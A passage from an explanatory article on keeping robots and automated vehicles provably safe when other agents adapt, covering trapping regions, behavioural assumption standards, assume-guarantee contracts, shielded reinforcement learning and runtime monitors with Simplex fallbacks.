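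The result does not carry over simply to a pavement, where the robot and the pedestrians share an interest in avoiding collisions. A guarantee still exists there, but it is weak. Suppose the robot meets a woman at a narrow spot, where they can pass if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise block each other. If the robot treats her as an enemy, the best it can do is toss a coin, which guarantees that they pass half the time whatever she does. A convention of keeping right lets them pass every time, but only while she follows it.

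A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows their part of any equilibrium is guaranteed at least the minimax value, whatever the opponent does. In other games, following an equilibrium may not protect a player. "Everybody keeps right" and "everybody keeps left" are both equilibria on the pavement, but a robot that keeps right where people keep left gets in their way. More players make the worst case worse, because the robot must allow for all of them acting together against it, however unlikely that is.

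### Fencing in agents that learn together

When several agents learn at once, they may never settle on fixed strategies. *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2023) cites a proof that no learning rule can guarantee that separately learning agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Czechowski and Oliehoek argue that safety often doesn't require one. For example, traffic lights that keep adjusting their timing are acceptable if every direction always gets enough green time.

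Their method represents all the agents' current strategies as a single point x in a space with one dimension for each adjustable setting. One round of learning moves the point to x + γF(x), where F gives the direction in which the agents' learning rules push it and γ is the step size. A closed, bounded region is a *trapping region* if a step from any point in it lands strictly inside it. Agents that start in the region can never leave, even if their strategies cycle forever. If the steps are small enough, checking the boundary is sufficient, because a point must reach the boundary before it can escape.

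Czechowski and Oliehoek give an example with two learners, each of whom controls one number. The first adjusts p to reduce p⁴ + cpq, and the second adjusts q to reduce q⁴ − cpq, where c sets how strongly they affect each other. The only equilibrium, p = q = 0, repels the learners, and they end up cycling around it. A square in which both numbers lie between −w and w traps them if c is less than 4w². This is because, at the edge where p = w, the first learner's own term pulls p back with strength 4w³, while the second learner can push it outwards with strength at most cw. The other edges work the same way. For w = 0.1 the limit is 0.04, and the verification program accepted the square at c = 0.03 and rejected it at c = 0.05. A region can therefore stop trapping agents when they begin to influence each other more strongly, even if none of them changes its learning method.

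A second example uses a traffic simulator with four junctions. Each junction divides a 60-second cycle between two directions and learns to reduce waiting. Czechowski and Oliehoek wanted every direction to keep at least 20 seconds of green, so their candidate region kept each junction's setting between 20 and 40 seconds. They tested 125 points on each of the region's eight faces, which took about half an hour on 32 processors, and the learning rules pushed inwards at every point. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because they had no formula for the simulator that would rule out an outward push between the tested points.

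The number of points grows exponentially with the number of settings. On the same grid, ten junctions would need about 39 million points instead of 1,000. Simulating them would take more than two years on the same processors, even if each simulation took no longer.

The larger restriction is that somebody must know the learning rules, which have to stay fixed even though the policies can change. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could approve the algorithms of automated road users before deployment by checking for a trapping region. This could work for traffic lights that one city owns, or for companies that submit their algorithms and don't replace them afterwards, but not for pedestrians, whose learning rules no authority can obtain.

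### Where the bounds come from

A maker who set the maximum pedestrian speed V to 15 m/s would never have to revise it, because no pedestrian will ever run that fast. Makers choose lower values because the robot would otherwise make too little progress, and those lower values depend on people's habits. A maker who measured only walkers might choose 1.5 m/s, which joggers exceed. Runners may also behave differently near traffic. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) describes an augmented-reality experiment in which 24 people walked or ran towards a junction as a simulated self-driving car approached. Participants collided with the virtual car three times, all while running.

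The engineering association IEEE's *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), known as IEEE 2846, defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of scenarios. The assumptions are limits on movement, such as how hard a vehicle may brake when the automated car is following it, or how fast a pedestrian crossing without a crosswalk may move, accelerate and turn.

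IEEE's working group on behavioural safety has also completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which it lists as awaiting publication. The amendment's scope is worded almost identically to the original's. Both exclude errors of perception and prediction and state that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

The standard needs numerical values before anyone can use it in a proof. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321, 2025) gives guidance on choosing these values, validating them and updating them as a scenario unfolds. These updates happen within an encounter, for instance when a standing pedestrian begins to walk. The published scope sets no date for reviewing, every few years, whether pedestrians in general have grown bolder.

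In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) show how a developer might obtain the numbers. They took almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, found the situations that matched four of the standard's scenarios, and used the highest value of each quantity as its limit. The highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s in 4,416 cases of pedestrians alongside a car, and zero in 73 cases of cyclists alongside a car.

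A limit set at a recorded maximum can fail even if nobody adapts. If behaviour stays the same and the cases are independent, the next pedestrian has a 1 in 4,417 chance of exceeding the maximum of the previous 4,416. In a fleet that passes 10,000 pedestrians a day, this would probably happen on the first day. The cyclist limit is worse, since a proof that used it would assume that cyclists never swerve. A developer can add a margin, and a runtime monitor can detect when somebody exceeds the limit, but neither makes the recorded maximum a physical bound.

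### Do people behave differently around automated vehicles?

Measuring how fast behavioural limits go out of date requires observing the same people or the same streets repeatedly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), seventeen people went through two runs of an experiment on crossing in front of an automated vehicle with light signals, and their crossing behaviour did not differ significantly between the runs. Two runs are enough to detect fast learning but not a habit that forms slowly. The simulated-driving studies in which people learned to ignore or anticipate a car's manoeuvres used more repetitions.

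In *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV summarises a related finding that cyclists who have encountered a self-driving shuttle before are more positive about it and less inclined to give way to it. This could reflect learning, though these cyclists may already have differed from the others before they met the shuttle.

Many other measurements compare behaviour towards automated and human-driven vehicles in a single period, so they can show a difference but not whether it is growing. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings by the self-driving cars of Waymo, a US driverless taxi company. It found 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in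 front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the human drivers. The difference was about as large when the comparison included only cases at similar speeds.

This could mean that drivers exploit a car they expect to be polite, or that they correctly judge a shorter gap to be safe in front of a car that brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues add that the Waymo car leaves more room ahead, which may also affect which gaps drivers accept. The typical driver who cut in was travelling 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap between them was growing at that moment. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, analysed lane changes in the same dataset but declined to draw conclusions about real traffic from it because the data contained inaccuracies. Their finding that cooperation increases over time comes from a simulation of repeated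 encounters.

For a worst-case guarantee, the extreme cases matter more than the median, and here they show the opposite pattern. Gaps under five metres made up 9.1 per cent of cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 14.4 per cent in front of human drivers. A designer who had taken a minimum gap from ordinary traffic would have underestimated how often drivers cut in fairly close to the Waymo car, but not how often they cut in very close.

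Smaller field tests have found that drivers respond to automated vehicles, but explanations for this differ. Chung and colleagues describe a test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps near an automated vehicle, and another in which drivers behaved differently only when they could see that the vehicle was automated. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites an argument that drivers' behaviour depends on their trust in the technology rather than on how the vehicle drives. If so, a news story could quickly change drivers' behaviour even if the vehicle's software stayed the same.

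Self-reports are weaker evidence still. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in US cities with driverless cars, most of whom encountered the cars regularly. Nineteen described being more cautious around the cars, and ten described people taking advantage of them. One interviewee enjoyed stepping off the kerb at the last second to make a car stop. The interviews are enough to refute an assumption that such behaviour never occurs, but they can't show how common it is or whether it is spreading.

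What people say they will do can also differ from what they do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews an online survey of 589 people in China, in which those with more trust in automated vehicles said they were more willing to cross in front of them. It also reviews a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people in Leeds, in which trust had no significant association with crossing decisions. The experiment was small and may have missed a real effect, but designers still should not use a questionnaire to estimate how often people will cross.

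### A field that publishes expiry dates

Cryptographers also depend on a bound that changes over time, and they plan for it. A typical proof shows that anyone who breaks a system could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, that experts believe can't be solved with a given amount of computing power. The proof covers every opponent within that limit, whatever method they invent, as long as the problem really is that hard. Official guidance then sets a lifetime for keys of each length. The US standards agency NIST stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used system based on factoring, after 2013. Public factoring challenges help track attackers' progress. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number, a record at the time, but anyone following NIST's guidance had stopped signing with 1,024-bit keys about six years earlier. Cryptographers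 can set such dates because computing effort describes most of what an opponent can do, and nobody has a comparable measure of what pedestrians can do.

### The price of caution

A robot maker could leave a large safety margin, as cryptographers do, but the distance formula shows that larger margins quickly become impractical. The table uses the delivery robot from the worked example. The table's last column gives the speed above which the robot must brake when someone is one metre away.

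| Assumed top speed of people | Clearance needed at 2 m/s | Robot's speed limit with a person 1 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 3.03 m | 0.71 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s (slow jog) | 4.18 m | 0.41 m/s |
| 6 m/s (sprint) | 8.21 m | 0.03 m/s |

If V is above about 6.6 m/s, the robot isn't allowed to set off. On a pavement where people pass within a metre, a bound too high for any sprinter to exceed effectively bans delivery robots.

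Mitsch and colleagues report the same effect indoors. One of their example robots can pass through a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance at 0.61 m/s if obstacles stand still, but at only 0.12 m/s if they may move at 1 m/s. For another robot, the safe speed at the door is zero if obstacles may move at 2 m/s.

Better modelling recovers some of the loss. The formula assumes that a robot accelerates as hard as it can whenever it isn't braking. A refined version uses the robot's actual choice of acceleration, so a delivery robot holding its speed may pass a walker one metre away at 0.81 m/s instead of 0.71. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a version in which the robot is responsible only for collisions with obstacles in its field of view. This lets it drive away from somebody close behind, but shifts responsibility for some collisions to the other person.

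No refinement guarantees that the robot reaches its destination. An obstacle that may move anywhere can block the robot's route and any other route it then chooses. To prove that a robot can get across an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the crossing obstacle always keeps moving at some minimum speed. Their safety proof therefore still holds when a person deliberately keeps blocking the robot, but their proof of progress does not.

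A cautious vehicle may also lose more time as others adapt to it. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument that if an automated vehicle always yields, everyone else's best choice is to take the gap. If enough people work this out, the safety guarantee still holds, but deliveries keep getting slower.

Waymo's cars have become more assertive. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described two of them changing lanes together in a San Francisco tunnel. Some assertiveness is compatible with a worst-case proof. At 0.5 m/s, the delivery robot needs only about 0.75 metres of clearance from a walker, even one who turns back. But other road users can adapt to a new driving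 style, so measurements of how they treated the less assertive cars may no longer apply.

Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated vehicles should vary their behaviour slightly, to make them harder to exploit without compromising collision avoidance. Randomness helps the patrol robot in the same way. A delivery robot could vary how readily it yields while it has room to spare. But once a person is inside the safety distance, the proof requires the robot to brake, so a pedestrian who knows this can always make it brake by stepping closer.

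## What if each agent commits to limits on its own behaviour?

A worst-case guarantee becomes easier to provide if the other agents accept limits on their behaviour. Engineers express such limits in an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what a component requires from its surroundings and what it guarantees if those requirements are met. A component can be a part inside a machine or a whole car among cars from other makers.

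### The rule for combining promises

Researchers write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for the claim that every system which contains component C and satisfies A also satisfies G. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest rule for combining two such claims:

- Component 1 ensures g, whatever its surroundings do.
- Component 2 ensures the safety property, provided that g holds.
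- Therefore the two components running together ensure the safety property.

Engineers can check the two components separately instead of together, which saves a great deal of work. Ten components with a hundred states each have 10²⁰ combined states, but checking each component separately means examining only a thousand.

Take a line of cars. Every maker promises that its car never brakes harder than 6 m/s². Each car can brake at 5 m/s² or more, and starts braking within half a second of the car in front. If two cars travel at speed v, the rear one needs a gap of at least

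vτ + v²/2b − v²/2B

Here τ is the reaction time, b is the braking that the rear car can count on, and B is the hardest braking that the front car's contract allows. At 20 m/s, a gap of 10 + 40 − 33.3 = 16.7 metres is enough. Without the contract, the rear car has to allow for the hardest braking the front car is physically capable of. If that is 10 m/s², the gap rises to 30 metres.

The second car can keep to its braking limit only if it doesn't hit the first, because a collision would stop it far more abruptly than 6 m/s². So when the first car keeps to its limit, it helps the second keep to its own, which helps the third. Every follower needs the same small proof, however long the line is.

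Engineers can also replace a component without redoing anyone else's proof if the replacement *refines* the old contract, meaning that it assumes no more than the old component did and promises no less. Suppose an update halves the second car's reaction time to a quarter of a second and limits its braking to 5.5 m/s². The car now assumes less, because at the same gap it stays safe even if the car in front brakes at 7 m/s². It also promises more to the car behind, because its braking limit is lower. An update that let it brake at 8 m/s² would not be a refinement, even though its owner might well consider stronger braking safer, because the third car would then need 25 metres and have only 16.7.

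Refinement can make a guarantee last much longer when agents learn. A change in another agent's policy uses up none of the slack unless it crosses the limit agreed in the contract, whereas under the drift bound every change used up some. A maker could retrain its cars every night, and the other makers would have nothing to re-verify as long as each new version kept the contract. The first maker would still have to show that each new version complies.

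### Promises that depend on each other

In the line of cars, each car's promise depends only on the promises of the cars ahead. But agents often depend on each other. Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications*, point out that each part of a system belongs to the environment of the other parts, and is required to work properly only if its own environment does. Even if each of two agents is safe as long as the other is, it doesn't follow that either is safe.

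Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives a counterexample with two programs. One waits until y equals 1 and then sets x to 1. The other waits until x equals 1 and then sets y to 1. Each program will eventually set its variable to 1 if the other does, but if x and y both start at 0, the programs wait forever. Two delivery robots that meet at a gate, each programmed to let the other go first, would get stuck in the same way.

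Circular promises about safety can fail too. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* gives an example using components with no restrictions on their behaviour. Suppose two such robots approach a junction, and the property for both is that no robot ever enters it. Each robot satisfies the claim "if no robot ever enters the junction, then no robot ever enters the junction", but that claim is true whatever the robots do, so both are still free to drive in.

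Counting time steps fixes this. Each maker must now prove that if the other robot has kept its promise up to step t, its own robot keeps its promise at step t + 1. Suppose both promises hold at the start, and consider the first step at which a robot breaks one. Both robots had kept their promises until then, so both must also keep them at that step, which is a contradiction. The unrestricted robots can't meet this stronger requirement, so they no longer pass.

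Rushby checked a rule of this type with a theorem prover and describes a real case, the Time-Triggered Architecture for fault-tolerant computer systems. Its computers need to know which of them are working members of the group before they can synchronise their clocks, but they need synchronised clocks to establish membership. The dependency is no longer circular once the analysis includes time, because each task depends only on the other's result from the previous round. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) applies the idea to computer networks, writing the time explicitly into each assumption so that the components need no fixed order.

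This argument works for safety properties because every violation has a first moment. A promise that something will eventually happen has no such moment, since there is always more time to keep it. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* presents a method that covers these promises as well. However, Maier proved that any circular rule that lets engineers check each component separately and never approves an incorrect combination must fail to approve some correct ones.

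### Shields built from contracts

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies contracts to agents that learn. It uses *shields*, filters that block any action after which an agent might be unable to avoid an unsafe state. The agent can learn freely among the remaining actions, in training and after deployment.

The time to compute one central shield for a whole group grows exponentially with the number of variables, so Brorholt and colleagues computed a local shield for each agent in a fixed order. Each shield may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order, which prevents circular reasoning. The agents don't need to communicate once they are running.

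Their first case study was also a line of cars. Every second, each follower chooses to brake at 2 m/s², coast, or accelerate at 2 m/s², and every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. The model fixes the braking limit, so no car has to promise it, but each follower does have to promise not to hit the car in front. A collision stops both cars, so a car hit from behind can no longer control its distance to the one in front, and it has no way to prevent the collision. A local shield is therefore possible only if each car can assume that the one behind won't hit it, so the researchers started at the back of the line and worked forwards.

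The computation of a central shield for three cars was stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When the maximum gap was cut from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and it could be reused for all nine followers in a line of ten cars because every follower faces the same problem.

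Their other case study was a chemical plant with ten connected storage units, where no unit may overflow and the last two must not run dry. The ninth unit's outside supplier can't meet peak demand alone, so its shield relies on a guarantee that the units feeding it won't run dry either. Computing the plant's shields took less than a second.

Brorholt and colleagues saw no violations in their tests of shielded cars. Cars that learned without shields still reached unsafe states in a significant share of runs, despite a heavy penalty for doing so. However, the best unshielded policy scored 36 per cent lower than the best shielded one on a measure based mainly on the gaps between cars, where lower is better, because its cars drove very close together and risked a crash. The method also depends on people writing suitable promises, which the researchers call "an art".

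A fixed order can exclude useful cooperation. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow circular promises by checking a whole contract at once. Their program starts with all the situations in which nobody has broken a promise. It removes any situation in which the agents cannot be given separate permissions that keep them within the remaining situations, and repeats this until no more can be removed. If the starting situation remains, the contract passes, and induction over time proves that the agents stay safe.

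Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In one, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through, relying on the others not to walk away. In this task and two others, local shields without contracts could not enforce the chosen safety property. Few combinations of promises passed the check. In a task with a line of cars, 22 of 12,001 passed, and in a food-gathering task, 390 of 4,097 did.

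Agents can change their policies at any time within an approved contract, but the contract can change only between episodes, when the simulation restarts. The guarantee therefore survives these policy changes, which a snapshot guarantee does not. However, the agents in these experiments work as a team, so the results provide little evidence about agents that would profit from breaking a promise.

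### Social laws

A *social law*, such as a rule to keep right, restricts everyone in a shared space. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues measure how much each agent can still achieve under such a law in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*. They calculate E, the utility an agent could expect if it planned alone while the others followed a default behaviour, usually doing nothing. The setting is *α-robust* if every agent still receives at least α·E when they all carry out such plans at once and obey the law. To find the largest α, an algorithm identifies each agent's best solo actions, then searches for the combination of those actions that is worst for each agent.

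In their smallest example, two robots stand in opposite corners of a four-square grid and want to swap places. A collision leaves both with nothing. Without a law, neither robot can be sure of getting anything, because the other might move into its path. If the law allows only clockwise moves, both arrive and α is 1.

A law can score well on α and still be a poor choice, because restrictions may reduce E. Fernandez and colleagues tested a law that makes every robot move slowly, at twice the cost per step. Slow moves never went astray, whereas fast ones did up to 40 per cent of the time. The law helped robots that passed each other in opposite lanes, but it only added cost for robots that swapped corners without a rule about direction, since they could still choose conflicting routes. A designer should therefore compare laws by α·E instead of by α.

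Social laws of this type offer less protection against learning than shields do. A shield works for every policy that uses only the permitted actions, but the value of α holds only if the agents obey the law and keep planning as if the others followed their default behaviour. If an agent learns to anticipate the others, the value of α may no longer hold, even if that agent always moves clockwise.

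### Outsiders, defectors and loopholes

Pedestrians and most human drivers are not bound by such contracts, and neither is the uncontrolled front car in the line that Brorholt and colleagues studied. The shields can account for all its possible moves only because the model limits its acceleration and braking to 2 m/s². Protection against agents outside the contract therefore still requires a fixed limit on their behaviour.

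An outsider can also undo the benefit of a contract between others. If a human driver cuts into the 16.7-metre gap, the car behind may have less than 12 metres left. It needs 30 metres behind a car that might brake at 10 m/s², so its guarantee lapses until it has dropped back. Fernandez and colleagues describe earlier work on *k-robust* norms, which still function when up to k agents disobey but are not guaranteed to if compliance falls more widely.

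Some agents that do sign will have a reason to defect. Suppose the first car in the line starts braking 25 metres before a fallen tree. Braking at 10 m/s², it would stop after 20 metres, but at the promised limit of 6 m/s² it would hit the tree at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its passengers would want it to break the promise, though much of the risk of doing so falls on the passengers behind. Keeping the promise doesn't protect the car behind either, because the tree stops the first car more abruptly than any brakes could. A realistic contract would need an exception for emergencies, and the followers would need larger gaps to allow for it.

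Fernandez and colleagues leave to future work whether agents have an incentive to accept a law. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) reviews methods for generating controllers automatically, some of which assume that other agents act rationally. That assumption may hold longer than a promise the agents don't want to keep, but it requires the designer to know what they want.

The same review warns that a controller that must uphold its guarantee only while other agents meet its assumptions can satisfy its contract by forcing them to violate those assumptions. The review recommends designing controllers that help other agents meet the assumptions instead.

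Harm can also come from behaviour the contract doesn't cover. The braking contract doesn't cover steering, so a car may swerve around a stopped lorry at the last moment without breaking it. The car behind then faces a stationary obstacle and needs 50 metres to avoid hitting it. Learning makes such omissions more dangerous, because a program tends to find permitted behaviour that benefits it. The shielded cars scored better for shorter following distances, so their training rewarded driving right up to the minimum safe distance, and a designer shouldn't count on agents staying well within their limits.

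Finally, somebody has to notice violations and act on them. Radar in the following car can measure how hard the car in front brakes, but not whether that car could brake at 5 m/s² if it had to, or whether its maker removed a shield in a recent update. Checking those things requires an inspector with access to the car, and enforcing the commitments requires an authority that can keep offenders off the road.

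### Keeping part of the guarantee

Once an assumption fails, a plain contract no longer obliges a component to do anything. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* argues that a good system should still satisfy its guarantees as well as possible. In the line of cars, suppose the first car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6. If the second car brakes at its permitted limit of 6, it hits the first at about 4.5 m/s. It could avoid the collision by braking at slightly more than 6.3, but that would exceed the limit it committed to. The third car would then have to brake at just over 5.2. The contract permits this but doesn't guarantee that the car can do it. The line could survive this violation if makers agreed on a higher emergency limit in advance and fitted slightly better brakes.

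Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. When their software detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions enough to include what just happened. It then tests whether a controller can still deliver all the guarantees, and weakens those too if none can. Finally, it builds a new shield from the revised specification.

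One of their tests used a mine pump, which must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The original contract assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, no action could satisfy both requirements, and the controller built from that contract failed in every test run. The repaired contract requires pumping only when there is no methane, and the adaptive shield satisfied it in every run. To guarantee that high water would eventually go down, the researchers also had to assume that methane would repeatedly disappear for long enough to pump.

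In the video game Seaquest, a submarine began to lose oxygen twice as fast as the contract assumed. The repair kept the guarantee that oxygen never runs out but dropped the requirement to reach certain depths. The adaptive shield again succeeded in every test, but the average score fell from about 225 in training to 59. Success here means meeting the repaired guarantees, so a shield can have a perfect success rate without meeting the original ones.

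When an assumption fails, how much of a guarantee survives depends on how the software rewrites that assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses a controller that gives two devices access to a shared data line on a chip. It must eventually serve each device, never serve both at once, and serve neither while the line is locked. The original contract assumed that the line is never locked. After one lock, an earlier repair method deleted this assumption, along with the guarantee that neither device gets access during a lock. A milder assumption, that a locked line always becomes available again, preserves every guarantee. In five case studies, the paper's new method found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

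The milder assumption is still a guess, because observing one lock doesn't show that locks end. Repairs of this type could fall behind an opponent that adapts, as the defences of the Go program KataGo did. Each repair must allow for the behaviour already seen, but the next variation may lie just outside what the repair allows. The 2026 method favours repairs that would also withstand further violations, which should help. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues leave adversarial and multi-agent settings to later work, and they warn that repair can become a bottleneck when assumptions break often.

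## How can a running system tell that its assumptions no longer hold?

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions or safety conditions still hold. It helps only if the system can still act safely after an alarm, so engineers pair it with a *fallback*, a simpler, verified behaviour such as braking to a stop.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to combine the two is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues introduced around 2000. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe its parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has verified, normally runs the machine. A verified controller serves as the fallback, and a decision module chooses between them in every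 control period:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. It checks whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety from that state.
4. If so, the machine carries out the action. If not, the fallback takes over.
5. Once the machine is well inside the safe region again, the unverified controller gets control back.

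In step 3, the monitor has to check that the system could still recover from the predicted state, which is a stricter test than whether that state is safe. A delivery robot travelling at 2 m/s, one metre from a walker, hasn't hit anybody, but it may no longer be able to stop in time. The stricter test is needed because, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, ordinary software can simply halt when it breaks a rule, but a physical machine can't go back and try something else.

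For the delivery robot, a learned controller could steer through the crowd while the decision module enforces the 3.03-metre clearance that the passive-safety proof requires at 2 m/s. The proof then covers the robot whatever the learned controller proposes. But the proof still assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s, and a monitor that only checks the controller's actions can't detect a pedestrian who does.

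### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer's method ModelPlex checks whether a running machine still behaves as its model allows. A safety proof shows that every run of the model is safe, so it covers the real machine's behaviour if that behaviour matches some run of the model. ModelPlex starts from a logical formula stating that some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. A theorem prover then eliminates the differential equations and open choices from the formula, leaving inequalities that a computer can evaluate at every sample. Because this derivation is itself a proof, the designer can't accidentally leave out an assumption that the safety proof needs.

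The method produces two kinds of monitor. Before the motors carry out a proposed action, a *controller monitor* checks whether the proof allows it. Mitsch and colleagues derived one for their robot that enforces the passive-safety proof's rules for braking and accelerating, and compares the measured speed of obstacles with the assumed maximum.

A *model monitor* checks whether the model could have produced what the sensors just measured. Suppose the delivery robot moves at a constant 2 m/s and takes a measurement every 0.1 seconds. Between two measurements, the robot moves 0.2 metres and a person who respects the speed limit moves at most 0.15 metres, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 0.35 metres. If it shrinks by 0.45 metres, the model could not have produced that measurement, and the monitor raises an alarm.

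An alarm of this kind means that the proof no longer applies, which isn't always dangerous. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a model in which a bouncing ball loses no speed when it hits the ground. The proof shows that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed when it bounces, which sets off the monitor's alarm, but it still stays below its starting height.

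Sensor errors delay detection. If each reading of the gap can be off by 6 centimetres, the measured change between two readings can be too large by 12 centimetres. The monitor has to tolerate that much error to avoid false alarms, so it may not detect a runner at 2.5 m/s until the third sample. Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to derive monitors that allow for such errors and for imprecise motors.

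### When an alarm comes too late

Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s and keeps 3.03 metres from a pedestrian, who then turns and runs straight at it at 2.5 m/s. The monitor detects the excess speed at the next sample, 0.1 seconds later, when the gap is 2.58 metres. The robot brakes immediately but needs a full second to stop, and in that second the two would together cover 3.5 metres. They collide about 0.77 seconds after the pedestrian starts to run, with the robot still moving at 0.65 m/s.

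For people who run at 2.5 m/s, the proof requires 4.18 metres, which also allows for a robot that was accelerating when the person turned. Faster sampling can't make up the difference, because a robot that braked the instant the pedestrian turned would still be moving at 0.35 m/s on impact. If sensor errors delayed the alarm until the third sample, it would hit at about 1.2 m/s.

In general, a monitor prevents harm only if

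detection delay + time to reach safety < time to harm

with all the times measured from the same event and the fallback running as soon as the alarm sounds. In the example, 0.1 seconds plus 1 second is longer than 0.77 seconds.

The condition is much easier to meet if the assumption fails while the person is still far away. When the robot's sensors detect a jogger ten metres away, the robot can stop within 1.1 seconds, with the jogger still about six metres from it. The monitor therefore protects people who jog along the pavement. It doesn't protect someone walking nearby who suddenly changes direction, or someone who runs out of a doorway, and the maker can cover those cases only by building in more clearance from the start.

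Mitsch and Platzer prove when a fallback can preserve safety. If a controller monitor rejects an action before it takes effect, the fallback can replace that action and keep the machine in the region the proof covers. If a model monitor finds a mismatch, the physical world has already departed from the model. The fallback would have preserved safety if it had taken over when the departure began and the world had followed the model from then on. Neither condition held for the robot, because the alarm came one sample late and the pedestrian kept running.

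### How far ahead a real robot had to look

Jäger and colleagues measured how much warning a Simplex system needs. Their robot, designed for tasks such as parcel delivery, had to stay within one metre of a planned path. They gave it two fallback controllers, one that could recover from a wider range of positions and one that recovered faster. Before the tests, they computed the states from which each fallback could recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller. They then injected faults into the unverified controller.

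In simulations that used the same equations as the model, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. Across 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres.

| Prediction on the real robot | Largest deviation from the path | Limit of 1 metre kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s ahead | 11.44 m | No |
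| 0.25 s ahead | 2.31 m | No |
| 0.5 s ahead | 1.11 m | Three violations |
| 0.75 s ahead | 0.68 m | Yes |

The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, so slow computation doesn't explain the failures. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, and the robot needed a longer prediction to compensate. Both fallbacks relied on that model, so having two did not solve the problem. All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred in tests that allowed switching between the fallbacks.

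The researchers found the longer setting by experiment, so the original proof doesn't show that it is long enough. At 0.75 seconds the fallback intervened 70 times without a violation. If the interventions were independent, this is still compatible with a failure rate of about 4 per cent. Predicting further ahead also means taking control from the better-performing controller more often.

In a final test, a neural network trained on recordings of a human operator drove the robot around an urban track three times. The system predicted 0.6 seconds ahead, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The test shows that the system can work outside the laboratory, but three runs are too few to reveal a rare failure.

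### Detecting a change in how often something happens

A monitor can disprove an assumption about maximum speed with a single measurement, but to test an assumption about how often violations occur, it has to count them over many missions. If a maker has certified that at most 1 per cent of missions include a violation, one collision or even several would be compatible with the certificate.

A standard method keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose the maker wants to know if the violation rate has risen from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. A violation is five times as likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 5. Each mission without a violation multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1,000. If the true rate stays at 1 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitor runs.

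If the rate is 5 per cent, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

per mission. An alarm therefore takes about ln(1000)/0.0413 ≈ 167 missions, which include about eight violations. A fleet that makes a thousand trips a day gets there in four hours, while a robot that makes twenty trips a day needs more than a week. In both cases the robots have hit about eight people by then, because the monitor learns only from violations.

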